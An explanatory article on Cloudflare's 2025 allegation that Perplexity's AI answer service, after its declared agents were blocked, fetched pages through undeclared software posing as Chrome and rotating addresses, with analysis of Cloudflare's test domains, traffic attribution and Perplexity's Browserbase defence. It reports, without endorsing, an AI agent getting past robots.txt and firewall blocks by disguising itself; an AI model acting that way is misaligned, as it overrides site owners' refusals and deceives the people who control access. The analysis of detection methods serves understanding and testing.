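# Cloudflare's 2025 accusation that Perplexity used stealth crawling

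## How websites identify automated visitors, and what Cloudflare alleged

Perplexity runs an AI service that answers users' questions by reading web pages. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors, and it sells those websites protection from unwanted software. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of reading websites that had barred it, by disguising its software as an ordinary Chrome browser and switching network addresses when a site refused it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page in response to a user's question is not crawling, a term that usually means visiting many pages automatically to build an index or a dataset.

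### What a website can tell about a visitor

When someone asks Perplexity whether a new restaurant is any good, the software may need the restaurant's own web page. To get it, the software sends a request, which is a few lines of text, to the server that holds the page. One line specifies the page, and another, the user-agent string, gives the name of the software making the request. The server sends back the page or a refusal.

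The sender writes the user-agent string and can put anything in it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues printed two such strings in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, the Cloudflare post that started the dispute. One belongs to a declared Perplexity agent, meaning software that names itself truthfully, and contains "Perplexity-User/1.0" and a link to a page about the agent. The other describes Chrome 124 on a Mac. Both strings open with "Mozilla/5.0" although neither program is Mozilla, so the string can't be taken literally.

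For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites under the name ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's agent for fetching pages at a user's request. Their requests came from a university campus and had no connection to OpenAI. Of these sites, 74% returned the same page they gave a Chrome browser, 5% returned an altered page, and 21% refused the request.

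The IP address is harder to falsify because the server sends the page to that address, and a sender who made one up would never receive it. The sender can still change the address by making the request from a different machine. Each address belongs to a larger network, such as a home broadband provider, a university or a cloud company, and each of these networks has an autonomous system number (ASN). The request doesn't include the ASN, so the site looks it up from the address. Addresses often change within one network, but a new ASN means the request came through a different network.

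Because IP addresses are hard to fake, AI companies publish lists of the ones their agents use. A site that receives a request identified as Perplexity-User can check whether the address is on Perplexity's list. If it isn't, someone else is probably using the name. The check makes a practical difference. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real page-fetching agent, which uses published addresses, request pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, and 77% of those pages came through. But the list only helps with requests that use the agent's name. If a request has Chrome's user-agent string and comes from an unlisted address, the site can't use a list to determine whether it came from a person or from some company's software.

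Two further kinds of evidence can help in such cases: the technical fingerprint of the visiting software, such as how it sets up an encrypted connection or whether it runs the scripts on a page, and its behaviour over time. Commercial bot detection weighs both alongside the name and address. Cloudflare said that it had picked out the disguised traffic by "a combination of machine learning and network signals", and gave little further detail. It inferred from patterns that the traffic came from Perplexity, since the requests themselves did not carry Perplexity's name.

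### robots.txt and the network block

A site owner who wants to keep some software away has a polite method and a forcible one. The polite one is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed place on the site that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, adopted a fuller version in September 2022 under the number RFC 9309. A complete file can be as short as this:

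```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names a crawler, the second bars it from the whole site, and the third allows it into one folder. The last two rules conflict for pages in that folder. Under the standard, the rule with the longer matching path applies, so PerplexityBot may read the press pages and nothing else. The file does not name Perplexity's other agent, Perplexity-User. An owner can set rules for all unnamed agents by writing an asterisk in place of a name, but this file has no such entry, so no rule applies to Perplexity-User.

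*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), published as RFC 9309, sets out what crawlers "must" and "should" do. A crawler that has downloaded a site's robots.txt file must follow every rule it can parse. It must look for the rules under its own name and, if there are none, follow those under the asterisk. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it must assume that the entire site is off limits. If the site has no such file, the crawler may access anything. Crawlers choose their own names, and the name a crawler looks for in robots.txt "should" also appear in its user-agent string.

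All this binds only those who choose to follow the standard, which includes the sentence "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Koster warns owners that listing a private folder in robots.txt makes its location public, and recommends real security, such as a password, for anything that needs protecting. The format was a convenient way to keep search engines out of parts of a site they had no reason to visit, and owners have since used it for much more. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text that AI training collections drew from their most actively maintained sites in April 2023, and more than a quarter of it by April 2024. The same proposal describes robots.txt as a statement of preference that people now expect to work as a licensing system.

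The forcible method is a network block, which does not depend on the visitor's cooperation. The site owner, or a company acting for the owner, sets a firewall rule that compares each request with a description of unwanted visitors and refuses the ones that match. A refused visitor gets the error code 403 Forbidden and no content.

An owner can use either method without the other. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out that a firewall may refuse a crawler that robots.txt allows, or admit one that it disallows. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals they recorded for AI agents that fetch pages for users had no matching restriction in the site's robots.txt.

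A block stops only the visitors that match its rule. A rule that refuses anything called "PerplexityBot" stops visitors that give that name and lets the rest through. Rules based on addresses, networks or fingerprints catch more automated visitors, but they may also block people.

### The two companies

Perplexity has two declared agents. PerplexityBot visits pages in advance to build the company's search index, while Perplexity-User fetches pages in response to user requests, as in the restaurant example. Akamai, another large network company, sorts them the same way. Its *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior* lists PerplexityBot among the "AI search crawlers" and Perplexity-User among the "AI fetchers". Cloudflare's public traffic statistics for July 2025, the month before the accusation, also placed Perplexity-User under "User action". The agent's requests rose and fell with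 the time of day, as one would expect if people's questions triggered them. Nobody in the dispute denies that much of Perplexity's traffic begins with a person's question.

Cloudflare's customers route their traffic through its network, which lets it filter or refuse requests before they reach the customer's server. In a press release of 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) put its share of the web at 20%. It can therefore see the same visitor at thousands of unrelated sites, which no single site owner can do, and this is a large part of why its accusation carried weight.

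Cloudflare also had money at stake. The same press release announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, by asking the owner of each new domain at sign-up whether to let them in. Existing customers had been able to block them with one click since September 2024, and more than a million had done so. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a trial, opened the same day, in which a site owner can let a crawler in free, refuse it, or set a price per request. If the owner sets a price, the crawler receives it with another error code, 402 Payment Required, and can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes the earnings on to the publisher. It has to know which crawler is asking, since otherwise one company could run up another's bill. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), the chief executive, Matthew Prince, described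 a future marketplace in which AI companies would pay most for writing that fills gaps in their systems' knowledge.

Five weeks before it accused Perplexity, Cloudflare had started a new line of business that depended on telling AI crawlers from people and blocking those that would not pay, since crawlers that can get around a block have no reason to pay. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* gave readers this background before setting out either side's case, which seems right. Cloudflare's commercial interest is a reason to examine its evidence closely, but hardly a reason to dismiss it, because a company that sells bot identification has a good deal to lose by publicly naming the wrong culprit. Perplexity has an obvious interest too, since its answer service depends on being able to read web pages.

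### The accusation and the reply

In a post of 4 August 2025, Cloudflare said customers had complained that Perplexity was still accessing their content after they disallowed it in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were working, then ran its own test on newly registered domains. It reported that when a site refused the declared agent, further requests arrived with a Chrome user-agent string, from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and from changing ASNs. It also said that the software behind these requests ignored robots.txt or sometimes never fetched it, and was making millions of requests a day across tens of thousands of domains. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots, a list of automated visitors it has checked and considers honest and well behaved. It also updated its ready-made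 rule for blocking AI crawlers, which is available to customers on free plans too, to cover the disguised traffic.

Perplexity denied the charge the same day. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told TechCrunch that the post was a "sales pitch", that its screenshots showed Perplexity had accessed no content, and that the bot in question "isn't even ours". CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers* repeats these remarks. By 5 August, Perplexity had published a long reply, *Agents or Bots* (2025). It argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is doing something different from crawling, and that Cloudflare had apparently confused Perplexity with Browserbase, a firm that rents out web browsers that run on a company's servers under the control of software, known as cloud browsers. Perplexity said that it used Browserbase only occasionally, for specialised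 tasks. It also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them.

### Obeying a site and being honest with it

Cloudflare accused Perplexity of reading pages whose owners had asked it to stay away, and of hiding that it was the one reading them. These are separate complaints, because an agent can do either without the other.

Corral and colleagues write that Perplexity's declared software, as well as the disguised kind, tried to get content from test sites whose robots.txt barred every automated visitor. If Cloudflare's account is right, the declared software ignored robots.txt but gave its real name, so a site owner who objects can block it by that name.

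Many sites, by contrast, have no objection to AI agents. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies in October 2026 and found only five that closed any of six common pages to agents fetching for a user. Agents that visit through a rented cloud browser do not usually name themselves. They look like standard Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, according to TollBit (2025), a vendor with a stake in the market for AI traffic. When such an agent visits a site that allows it, it breaks no rule in the robots.txt file, but the owner takes it for a human reader and would have no name to put in a rule if it became a nuisance.

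Sites often refuse AI agents by name. Chen and colleagues sent requests that were identical except for the user-agent string. They found that 18% to 28% of sites refused requests that used the names of AI agents, while 5.7% refused a made-up name for an unknown research bot and 0.5% refused Firefox's name. An operator that identifies its agent honestly is therefore more likely to be refused than one that gives a browser's name. This creates a motive for disguise, but it doesn't show whether Perplexity acted on it.

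The complaints about robots.txt and disguise need separate answers. If fetching a page for a user is not crawling, as Perplexity argues, then perhaps Perplexity-User need not obey robots.txt, but that would not justify identifying its requests as Chrome. The technology writer John Gruber made this point in Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025), objecting that Perplexity had not even tried to explain the false user-agent string. This is a little unfair, because Perplexity denied that the requests were its own, which would fully explain the string if true. But that is a factual claim about whose traffic Cloudflare saw, and Perplexity's reply offers no other defence against the charge of disguise.

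## Cloudflare's test on newly registered domains

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their content, even though they could see the firewall blocking both of Perplexity's declared user agents.

That didn't yet prove that anyone had got past the firewall, because an AI service can describe a page without visiting it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites, submitted them to search engines and asked chatbots about them. They then took half of the sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all bots on the other half. Neither measure did much to stop chatbots from repeating content that a search engine had already indexed, because chatbots can answer from stored copies, either their own or a search engine's. If Perplexity summarises an article after the publisher has blocked it, the summary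 may therefore come from a copy made before the block.

### The experiment

Cloudflare therefore ran a planted-page test, which involves putting content where only a forbidden visit could find it and then checking whether an AI service can describe it. Corral and colleagues report buying several new domains with names similar to testexample.com and secretexample.com. No search engine had indexed the domains, and Cloudflare had not made them discoverable to the public. Cloudflare used robots.txt files to tell all automated visitors to stay out of each site, and firewall rules to block any request from Perplexity's two declared agents.

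Cloudflare's staff then asked Perplexity questions about these domains. They expected it to have no information to draw on, but it gave them "detailed information regarding the exact content" of the sites.

Cloudflare also saw Perplexity's declared agent request the pages under its own name and get blocked by the firewall. Requests identifying themselves as Chrome then arrived from unlisted IP addresses and more than one ASN. Corral and colleagues add that the software behind these requests switched IP addresses in response to the restrictions. In a screenshot caption, they describe Perplexity as not checking whether a robots.txt file existed.

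Cloudflare found that when it also blocked the Chrome-like requests, Perplexity still produced answers using other sources, including other websites. These answers were vaguer and lacked details from the original pages.

Corral and colleagues give this last observation only two sentences, but it is probably the most informative one in the post. Without it, we would know only that the Chrome-like requests and the detailed answers occurred together. New websites can attract many automated visitors unrelated to any user's question. Each site in Seiden and colleagues' study drew between 313 and 674 distinct visitors, counting each combination of user-agent string and network as one, although those researchers had publicised their sites and Cloudflare had not. Some Chrome-like traffic on a test domain could therefore be unrelated to Perplexity. But if blocking a particular set of requests makes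 Perplexity's answers worse, those requests were probably supplying information for them.

But no other website should have described the contents of a secret domain, so it is unclear which "other websites" Perplexity could have used. It may have found pages about similar names or subjects. Or Cloudflare may have made this observation on its customers' sites, in which case it still counts against Perplexity but comes from pages whose history Cloudflare didn't control. It is also unclear how many addresses or networks were involved in the experiment itself, because Corral and colleagues describe the changing addresses in a paragraph that also mentions tens of thousands of domains, which can't all be test domains.

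### What the design rules out

Because the domains were new, Perplexity's index could not already contain the pages, no search engine held a copy, and no other site had quoted them. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding 'crawling activity'* reasonably infers that Perplexity had to access the sites to answer. The main alternative is that Perplexity guessed, because a language model can produce something plausible about a website from its name alone. The phrase "exact content" suggests much more than a guess, but Cloudflare doesn't explain how it told the difference.

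The blanket prohibition in robots.txt covered both Perplexity-User and PerplexityBot, so the owner's wishes were clear. Perplexity can still argue that robots.txt doesn't govern pages fetched for a user.

Cloudflare's accusation that Perplexity disguised its crawler depends on the firewall rules. If Cloudflare had relied on robots.txt alone, Perplexity-User could have ignored the file and read the page under its own name. Because the firewall blocked both declared agents, Perplexity must have received the text through other software, assuming the firewall caught every declared request. Cloudflare runs the firewall and is well placed to know whether it did, but outsiders can't check.

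The undeclared activity almost certainly came from a bot. Cloudflare's bot detection classified all of it as automated, and none of it could pass a "managed challenge", a check Cloudflare can put in front of a page to let people through and stop programs.

### What it leaves open

Corral and colleagues call the undeclared visitor a "crawler" throughout, but their test couldn't have detected crawling in the usual sense. The questions named the domains, so any visit that followed was a fetch requested by a user, which is what Perplexity says its assistant does.

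A longer wait would not have helped either, because crawlers find new sites through links and existing indexes, and Cloudflare had deliberately kept its domains out of both. Keeping the domains secret ruled out old copies of the pages, but it also made the test very unlikely to detect crawling that no user had prompted. Testing for such crawling would require pages that a crawler can find but nobody asks about. Cloudflare's larger claim, that undeclared crawling occurred across tens of thousands of domains, therefore has to rest on its traffic data.

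The test also can't establish who sent the Chrome-like requests. They may have come from Perplexity's own servers or from a contractor, such as the cloud browser company Browserbase. The test does connect Perplexity to the use of the text. Someone asked Perplexity about a site, software fetched the page, and the contents appeared in Perplexity's answer. If a contractor fetched the page, it presumably did so because Perplexity wanted it. A site owner who had refused Perplexity by name would have much the same complaint either way, although "Perplexity disguised its crawler" would be inaccurate if a contractor sent the requests.

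### The comparison with ChatGPT

Cloudflare repeated the test with OpenAI's ChatGPT under two conditions. In one, robots.txt prohibited access, and OpenAI's page-fetching agent, ChatGPT-User, stopped after downloading that file. Cloudflare saw no further visits from other user agents or third-party bots.

ChatGPT-User had stopped after fetching the robots.txt file, so that test couldn't show how it would respond to a block page. Cloudflare then removed the robots.txt prohibition and served a block page instead. ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no requests followed from any other user agent.

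The comparison makes it harder to dismiss the Chrome-like requests as background traffic. If every new domain attracted them, they should have appeared in the ChatGPT test too. The comparison also shows that an assistant can stop when a site disallows crawling, even if a user has asked about that site.

The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because Perplexity faced the robots.txt prohibition and the firewall together, while ChatGPT faced them one at a time. Corral and colleagues don't report how Perplexity behaved when only one of the two was in place, so it is hard to tell what triggered the Chrome-like requests. They attribute the change of identity to the network block in one passage, but in another they say the software changed addresses in response to both the block and robots.txt. A comparison with a single competitor is also weak evidence of what was normal among AI companies at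 the time.

The ChatGPT result describes August 2025 only. It is consistent with *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which found in server logs that ChatGPT-User fully complied with a rule disallowing access. OpenAI has since changed its policy and now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to this agent. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's page-fetching through its API between September and November 2026 and found that ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt. The file on the test sites allowed all crawlers, so the agent broke no rule there, but it could not have followed a restriction without reading the file.

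OpenAI's response to an outright refusal seems to have changed less. When the researchers' server answered with the error code 403 Forbidden, OpenAI sent only that one request. The researchers had put a tag for each AI service in the web addresses they asked about, and they matched requests to services by that tag rather than by the user-agent string. They would therefore have seen a second attempt at the same address under a browser's name.

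### What Cloudflare did not publish

Cloudflare wrote that it had used "multiple" domains but did not say how many, how many questions it asked, or how often a Chrome-like request followed a refusal. It published no raw logs and none of the IP addresses or ASNs behind the undeclared requests. It supported its account with screenshots, a diagram of one example, and a table of the two user-agent strings and their estimated daily traffic.

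There is a decent reason to withhold some of these details, because if Cloudflare explained how it recognised the disguised software, the operator could change whatever gave it away. That reason hardly applies to the number of domains or questions, and only weakly to logs from a few test sites that had served their purpose. The IP addresses would have been especially useful, because outsiders could have looked up the networks they belonged to and perhaps learned whether a cloud browser company was involved.

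Perplexity complained about this secrecy and also said that the diagram Cloudflare had presented as Perplexity's crawling workflow "bears no resemblance to how Perplexity actually works". Perplexity did not publish a corrected version or explain what its software does when a website refuses it access.

### What a repeat would need

An outsider could start a similar test without Cloudflare's network, using a few new domains, a server that logs every request and an account with Perplexity. The cost is also small. Chen, Canini and colleagues spent about $400 on fees to AI companies for a much larger set of experiments.

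They and Seiden and colleagues also developed methods that would make a repeat of the test more convincing than the original. One is to plant codes in the pages that nobody could guess. Seiden and colleagues drew each planted detail from at least 1,000 possible values, so a chatbot that had never seen the page would match one by luck about once in a thousand tries, and two about once in a million. Codes like these would address the possibility that Perplexity guessed from the domain name.

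Their other technique is to give each visitor a different version of the page. Suppose a site's page about a fictional woman gives her hometown as New York to a Chrome-like visitor from one network, and as Los Angeles to a similar visitor from another. If Perplexity then answers that she comes from Los Angeles, it almost certainly used the second visitor's copy. This would link particular requests to particular answers directly, whereas Cloudflare had to infer the link from how answers got worse when it blocked the requests. Most outsiders also lack the detection system needed to block these requests so selectively.

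Every trial would also need a new page. AI services keep copies of pages they have fetched and store a record of failed fetches. After a failed fetch, OpenAI sent Chen, Canini and colleagues no new request for about 25 minutes, even though they had repaired the page in the meantime. A tester who reused the same page could easily mistake the lack of requests for compliance with the site's crawling ban.

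It would also help to separate the two obstacles that Perplexity met together:

| robots.txt | Firewall and the declared agents | What the tester would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everyone | Admits them | Whether the service uses its own name when it is welcome |
| Forbids everyone | Admits them | Whether the prohibition alone stops the declared agent |
| Allows everyone | Refuses them | Whether a refusal alone leads to undeclared requests |
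| Forbids everyone | Refuses them | Whether Cloudflare's result holds up |

Another domain that nobody asks about would show how much Chrome-like traffic arrives anyway. Each condition should run several times, since chatbots' behavior can vary from one question to the next. Chen, Canini and colleagues generally used at least three runs.

Even a careful repeat of the test might not reveal whose machines sent the requests. If the addresses belong to a general cloud company or a home broadband provider, identifying the sender would require records from Perplexity or its suppliers. Corral and colleagues also predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once they published, so finding nothing now would be weak evidence that Cloudflare was wrong in 2025. Only Cloudflare's own logs could confirm the original result.

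### Perplexity's answers

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave the company's most direct response to the experiment. He denied that the bot was Perplexity's, and CyberScoop quotes him as telling TechCrunch that Cloudflare's screenshots "show that no content was accessed". In a separate statement to The Verge, Perplexity called Cloudflare's post a "publicity stunt" that contained "a lot of misunderstandings", according to ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'*.

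The remark about the screenshots contradicts Cloudflare, which presented them as examples of Perplexity answering questions about sites it should not have been able to read. As quoted, Dwyer doesn't say which screenshots were meant or why they showed that no content was accessed. Cloudflare says that Perplexity gave detailed answers until Cloudflare blocked the Chrome-like requests, and vague ones afterward. A screenshot of a vague answer would show no access, so the contradiction could come from an innocent confusion. Comparing the full answers with the text of the test pages would settle the disagreement, but the written part of Cloudflare's post includes neither.

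Dwyer's denial that the bot belonged to Perplexity is easier to believe but helps the company less. If Perplexity's answers contained text from the test pages and the firewall had blocked its declared agents, some other software must have delivered that text. The denial could still be true if a supplier owned that software, but Perplexity would then have been using pages that the supplier had obtained by posing as a browser. Only the claim that no content was accessed would clear Perplexity of the whole charge.

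In its written reply, Perplexity does not repeat that claim or discuss the test domains. Its argument about Browserbase concerns millions of requests across the web and doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe a handful of unpublicised sites.

Perplexity's reply even makes part of Cloudflare's account more plausible. Perplexity says its assistant reads websites on demand, so it would be expected to visit a site that a user had just named. Perplexity doesn't say what happens if the site refuses.

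This silence isn't an admission. Perplexity said that Cloudflare had declined to answer its questions, and Cloudflare published only placeholders for the domain names, which would have made it hard for Perplexity to find the relevant questions in its own records. Still, Perplexity could have set up a blocked website and published what its own service did. It could have traced each request to its source more easily than any outsider.

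### "It only did what it was asked"

Other critics accepted that Perplexity had read the pages but saw nothing wrong with it. They argued that Cloudflare had asked an assistant about a website, and the assistant had done its job by visiting the site.

Perplexity's own defence is similar. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* reports that the company did not deny that its agents bypass robots.txt, but argued that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to software acting for that person.

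The critics' objection doesn't account for the Chrome-like requests, even if they are right about crawling and robots.txt. PC Gamer replied that Cloudflare seemed to object more to the workarounds and concealment than to AI agents themselves, and pointed out that ChatGPT had accepted being blocked. ChatGPT did so even though the people who asked it about the test sites wanted an answer just as much as those who asked Perplexity.

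Perplexity-User went to the site because a user asked a question. It is less clear that the user authorised a second attempt under another name after the site refused the first. The user normally doesn't know about the refusal, and so hasn't asked anyone to get around it.

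## The traffic figures and the dispute over whose requests they were

Cloudflare's larger claim, that Perplexity disguised its software across tens of thousands of domains, rests on two estimates of daily traffic. Corral and colleagues printed one beside each user-agent string:

| User-agent string | Cloudflare's estimate |
|---|---|
| Perplexity-User | 20–25 million requests a day |
| Chrome 124 on a Mac | 3–6 million requests a day |

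If all of these requests came from Perplexity, between 11% and 23% of them were disguised. The lower figure is based on 3 million disguised requests and 25 million declared ones, and the higher on 6 million and 20 million. Cloudflare gave no count for PerplexityBot, the index crawler, so the disguised share of all Perplexity's requests would be smaller.

Perplexity disputed only the figure in the second row. It said those requests came from Browserbase, a cloud browser company, and were unrelated to Perplexity, and that it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. The two companies' figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the dispute is over how Cloudflare decided whose requests these were.

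### The Chrome string

Cloudflare can't have learned much from the string itself. It includes "Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7" and "Chrome/124.0.0.0", but Google froze most of these details some years ago to make people harder to track. Chrome now gives the same macOS version and an Intel processor on every Mac, whatever the machine really is, and replaces everything after the main version number with zeros. Any Mac running Chrome 124 would normally send exactly the string that Cloudflare published.

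Probably few Macs in ordinary use were still running Chrome 124 by August 2025. Google released that version in April 2024 and had reached version 138 by the time of the accusation, and Chrome normally updates itself. But some people run old browsers, and programmers often paste a browser's user-agent string into a script and leave it there for years. A search for this string alone would find Macs with outdated browsers and many unrelated bots. Neither company published an estimate of how many real people were sending the string.

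Corral and colleagues write that Perplexity was "repeatedly modifying" its user agent, but they print only one Chrome string and don't say whether the estimate of 3–6 million requests includes any that used other strings.

### How anonymous traffic gets attributed

Cloudflare gave no details of the machine learning and network signals it had used, but the general method is well known. An analyst starts with requests whose sender has been identified and looks for features they share, such as the order in which the software lists its technical settings, the networks it uses and the timing of its visits. The analyst then searches the rest of the traffic for the same combination. Machine learning helps because no single feature is decisive and a program can weigh hundreds at once.

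The test domains could have given Cloudflare its starting sample. Hardly anyone else knew those sites existed, so a Chrome-like visit just after someone asked Perplexity about one of them was very likely connected to the question. Cloudflare could then have looked for visitors with the same fingerprint at its customers' sites. Cloudflare didn't say whether it did this.

The main weakness of the method is that a fingerprint identifies software and the machine it runs on, which several companies may share. *Browserbase* (Dhami, 2025), an investor's profile of the company, describes a service that lets customers start thousands of ready-made Chromium browsers. Some customers use them to collect prices or test their own websites, and AI assistants use them to answer questions about current events. Requests from these customers could look much alike to a website. If Cloudflare learned the fingerprint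 from a visit that Perplexity made through Browserbase, it might have counted other customers' visits as Perplexity's.

On a network handling a trillion requests a day, a rule that wrongly matched just one request in a million would produce a million false matches daily. Cloudflare published no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether such errors significantly affected its figures for Perplexity.

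Cloudflare found that the undeclared visitors were all bots, but that doesn't establish which company's bots they were, because Browserbase's traffic is also automated.

Behaviour may help to separate customers who share a platform. Kasada reports in *The AI Browser Revolution* that agents built on Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models differ in their timing and in the order of their actions when they do the same task. Kasada sells bot detection, so it has reason to be optimistic. Even if it is right, these differences would identify the model, not the company using it, and Perplexity offers models from several developers that also supply other companies. A single page fetch also gives an observer little behaviour to study.

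Cloudflare had a better check available, because its network would have recorded both requests whenever the firewall refused Perplexity-User an obscure page on a customer's site and a Chrome-like visitor requested the same page, say, two seconds later. That could happen once by chance, but thousands of cases at sites with nothing else in common would tie the undeclared requests to Perplexity much more firmly than any fingerprint could. Corral and colleagues describe this sequence on the test domains, but they don't report how often it occurred elsewhere.

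Visits from Perplexity's own browser, Comet, could look like undeclared Perplexity traffic even though a person has the browser open. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), Comet appears to request pages from the user's own computer, so the visits come from a home IP address and carry a Chrome user-agent string. Comet is unlikely to account for many of the disputed requests, because it came out in July 2025 and would have been built on a much newer Chromium than version 124. Perplexity didn't suggest it as the explanation either.

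### The Browserbase explanation

Perplexity first said that the bot "isn't even ours", without mentioning Browserbase. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity accused of scraping websites even when told not to* reported this denial without saying whose bot it was. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes a later post on X in which Perplexity said that Cloudflare had apparently confused it with "3-6M daily requests of unrelated traffic from BrowserBase". Perplexity said it used the service only for "highly specialized tasks", at under 45,000 requests a day. It had also pointed to a third party's crawler when it faced similar accusations in 2024.

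Perplexity reached this explanation by elimination. In a passage of its long reply quoted by Daring Fireball, it says that without answers from Cloudflare it can "only narrow this down to two possible explanations". Either Cloudflare wanted publicity and Perplexity, which describes itself as a Cloudflare customer, was a useful name, or Cloudflare mistook Browserbase's requests for Perplexity's. In the next paragraph, Perplexity treats the misattribution as established and calls Cloudflare's errors "disqualifying".

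Perplexity is well placed to know how much it used Browserbase, since it presumably paid for the service, but it had no obvious way to know how many requests Browserbase's other customers were making. It took its figure of 3–6 million from Cloudflare's estimate and attributed the requests to a different source, so the figure isn't a second measurement.

However, Browserbase was big enough to have produced that much traffic. In a press release of 17 June 2025, Browserbase (2025) reported more than 50 million browser sessions so far that year, for over 1,000 companies including Perplexity. That works out at roughly 300,000 sessions a day. To make 3–6 million requests a day, each session would need to make only 10 to 20. Loading one ordinary web page can take dozens, because the browser fetches images, scripts and fonts separately. Cloudflare presumably counted only requests to sites on its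 own network, about a fifth of the web. If a fifth of the sessions went to those sites, each of those sessions would have needed 50 to 100 requests, which is still believable for a browser that opens a few pages.

But Perplexity could have produced the traffic too. If Perplexity-User was refused at the 18% to 28% rate that Chen and colleagues measured for AI agents in 2026, its 20–25 million daily requests would have led to 3.6 to 7 million refusals a day. Software that retried once after each refusal, under a browser's name, would have sent about as many requests as Cloudflare reported. The comparison is rough because the refusal rates come from a later year and count every site equally, however often Perplexity's users ask about it. Still, it means the size of the disputed traffic doesn't show which company was right.

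Two details fit the Browserbase explanation less well. Dhami lists CAPTCHA handling and a "stealth mode" among Browserbase's features, so one would expect at least some of its browsers to pass Cloudflare's challenges, but Cloudflare said none of the disputed traffic could. It would also be a little strange for a company that sells up-to-date managed browsers to send millions of requests a day as a version of Chrome from the previous year. Neither point is strong. Customers may not have switched those features on, and Cloudflare may be good at stopping browsers that use them.

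### How large an error Perplexity alleged

If Perplexity made 45,000 of the disputed requests, they were 1.5% of the total on Cloudflare's low estimate and 0.75% on its high one, and Cloudflare would have overcounted by a factor of 67 to 133. Perplexity put its use at less than 45,000, so by its account the overcount would be larger.

The real error might have to be even larger, because Perplexity's figure seems to cover all its use of Browserbase, on any website. If only a fifth of those requests went to sites on Cloudflare's network, Cloudflare would have seen about 9,000 a day and overcounted by a factor of 333 to 667. It would have had to mistake almost all of another company's traffic for Perplexity's. A shared fingerprint could cause such a mistake.

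Part of the gap may come from what each company counted as a "request", which neither defined. Cloudflare would normally use the word for a single exchange between a visitor and a server, so a browser that loads one page with 80 images and scripts might make 81 requests. Perplexity may have meant a single job that it sent to Browserbase. If each of 45,000 jobs led to about a hundred exchanges, the total would be 4.5 million, in the middle of Cloudflare's range. Only about 900,000 of those would reach Cloudflare's network on the assumption above, so the gap would shrink from a factor of hundreds to a factor of between three and seven. Cloudflare may also have counted only the pages themselves, in which case this explanation fails.

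### What follows under each account

If Cloudflare's count is right, Perplexity routinely disguised its software when answering questions. At 3 million requests a day, the undeclared software would have made about 35 requests every second. Perplexity could not reasonably call that occasional use, and its public denial would be false.

If Perplexity is right about the volume, Cloudflare seriously overstated the scale of the alleged wrongdoing. Even then, requests from other Browserbase customers can't explain the result on the test domains.

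Perplexity may have used Browserbase to fetch the test pages after the firewall refused Perplexity-User. Cloudflare may then have learned Browserbase's fingerprint from those visits and counted traffic from Browserbase's other customers as Perplexity's. This would explain nearly everything, and it would mean that Perplexity did get around the blocks through software that didn't give its name, but far less often than Cloudflare claimed. The evidence is consistent with this account, and Perplexity has conceded that it uses Browserbase, which makes the account possible.

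Perplexity didn't say what its "highly specialized tasks" were. Reading a plain test page isn't obviously specialised, unless the task counted as specialised because the page had refused Perplexity's usual agent. Even 45,000 requests a day would come to more than 16 million a year. That is only about 0.2% of what Perplexity-User sends, but if Perplexity used Browserbase only for sites that had refused its usual agent, those requests would be the ones that mattered to site owners.

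Commentators have sometimes made Perplexity's position look more contradictory than it is. Harrison (2025), in *Debating The Open Internet*, writes that Perplexity first denied owning the bot and later clarified that it was "in fact Perplexity's" but came from Browserbase. But Perplexity admitted only to a much smaller number of requests and called the 3–6 million unrelated to it. Harrison also reports the complaint that Perplexity contradicted itself by defending its fetching as a service to users while saying that the fetching was someone else's. Those two claims can both be true if the first is about the declared requests and the second about the undeclared ones. The fair criticism is that Perplexity said the bot "isn't even ours" without mentioning that it was renting browsers from Browserbase, the company it later blamed.

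### Whether hiring a contractor shifts the responsibility

If Browserbase did fetch the test pages for Perplexity, there is some sense in saying that the bot wasn't Perplexity's, because Browserbase runs the browsers and its systems send the user-agent string. Cloudflare now recognises this kind of arrangement in its bot directory. The entry, *Bot Information for Browserbase*, lists Browserbase as the operator but describes the bot's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. Cloudflare uses "direct" for bots whose operators control them.

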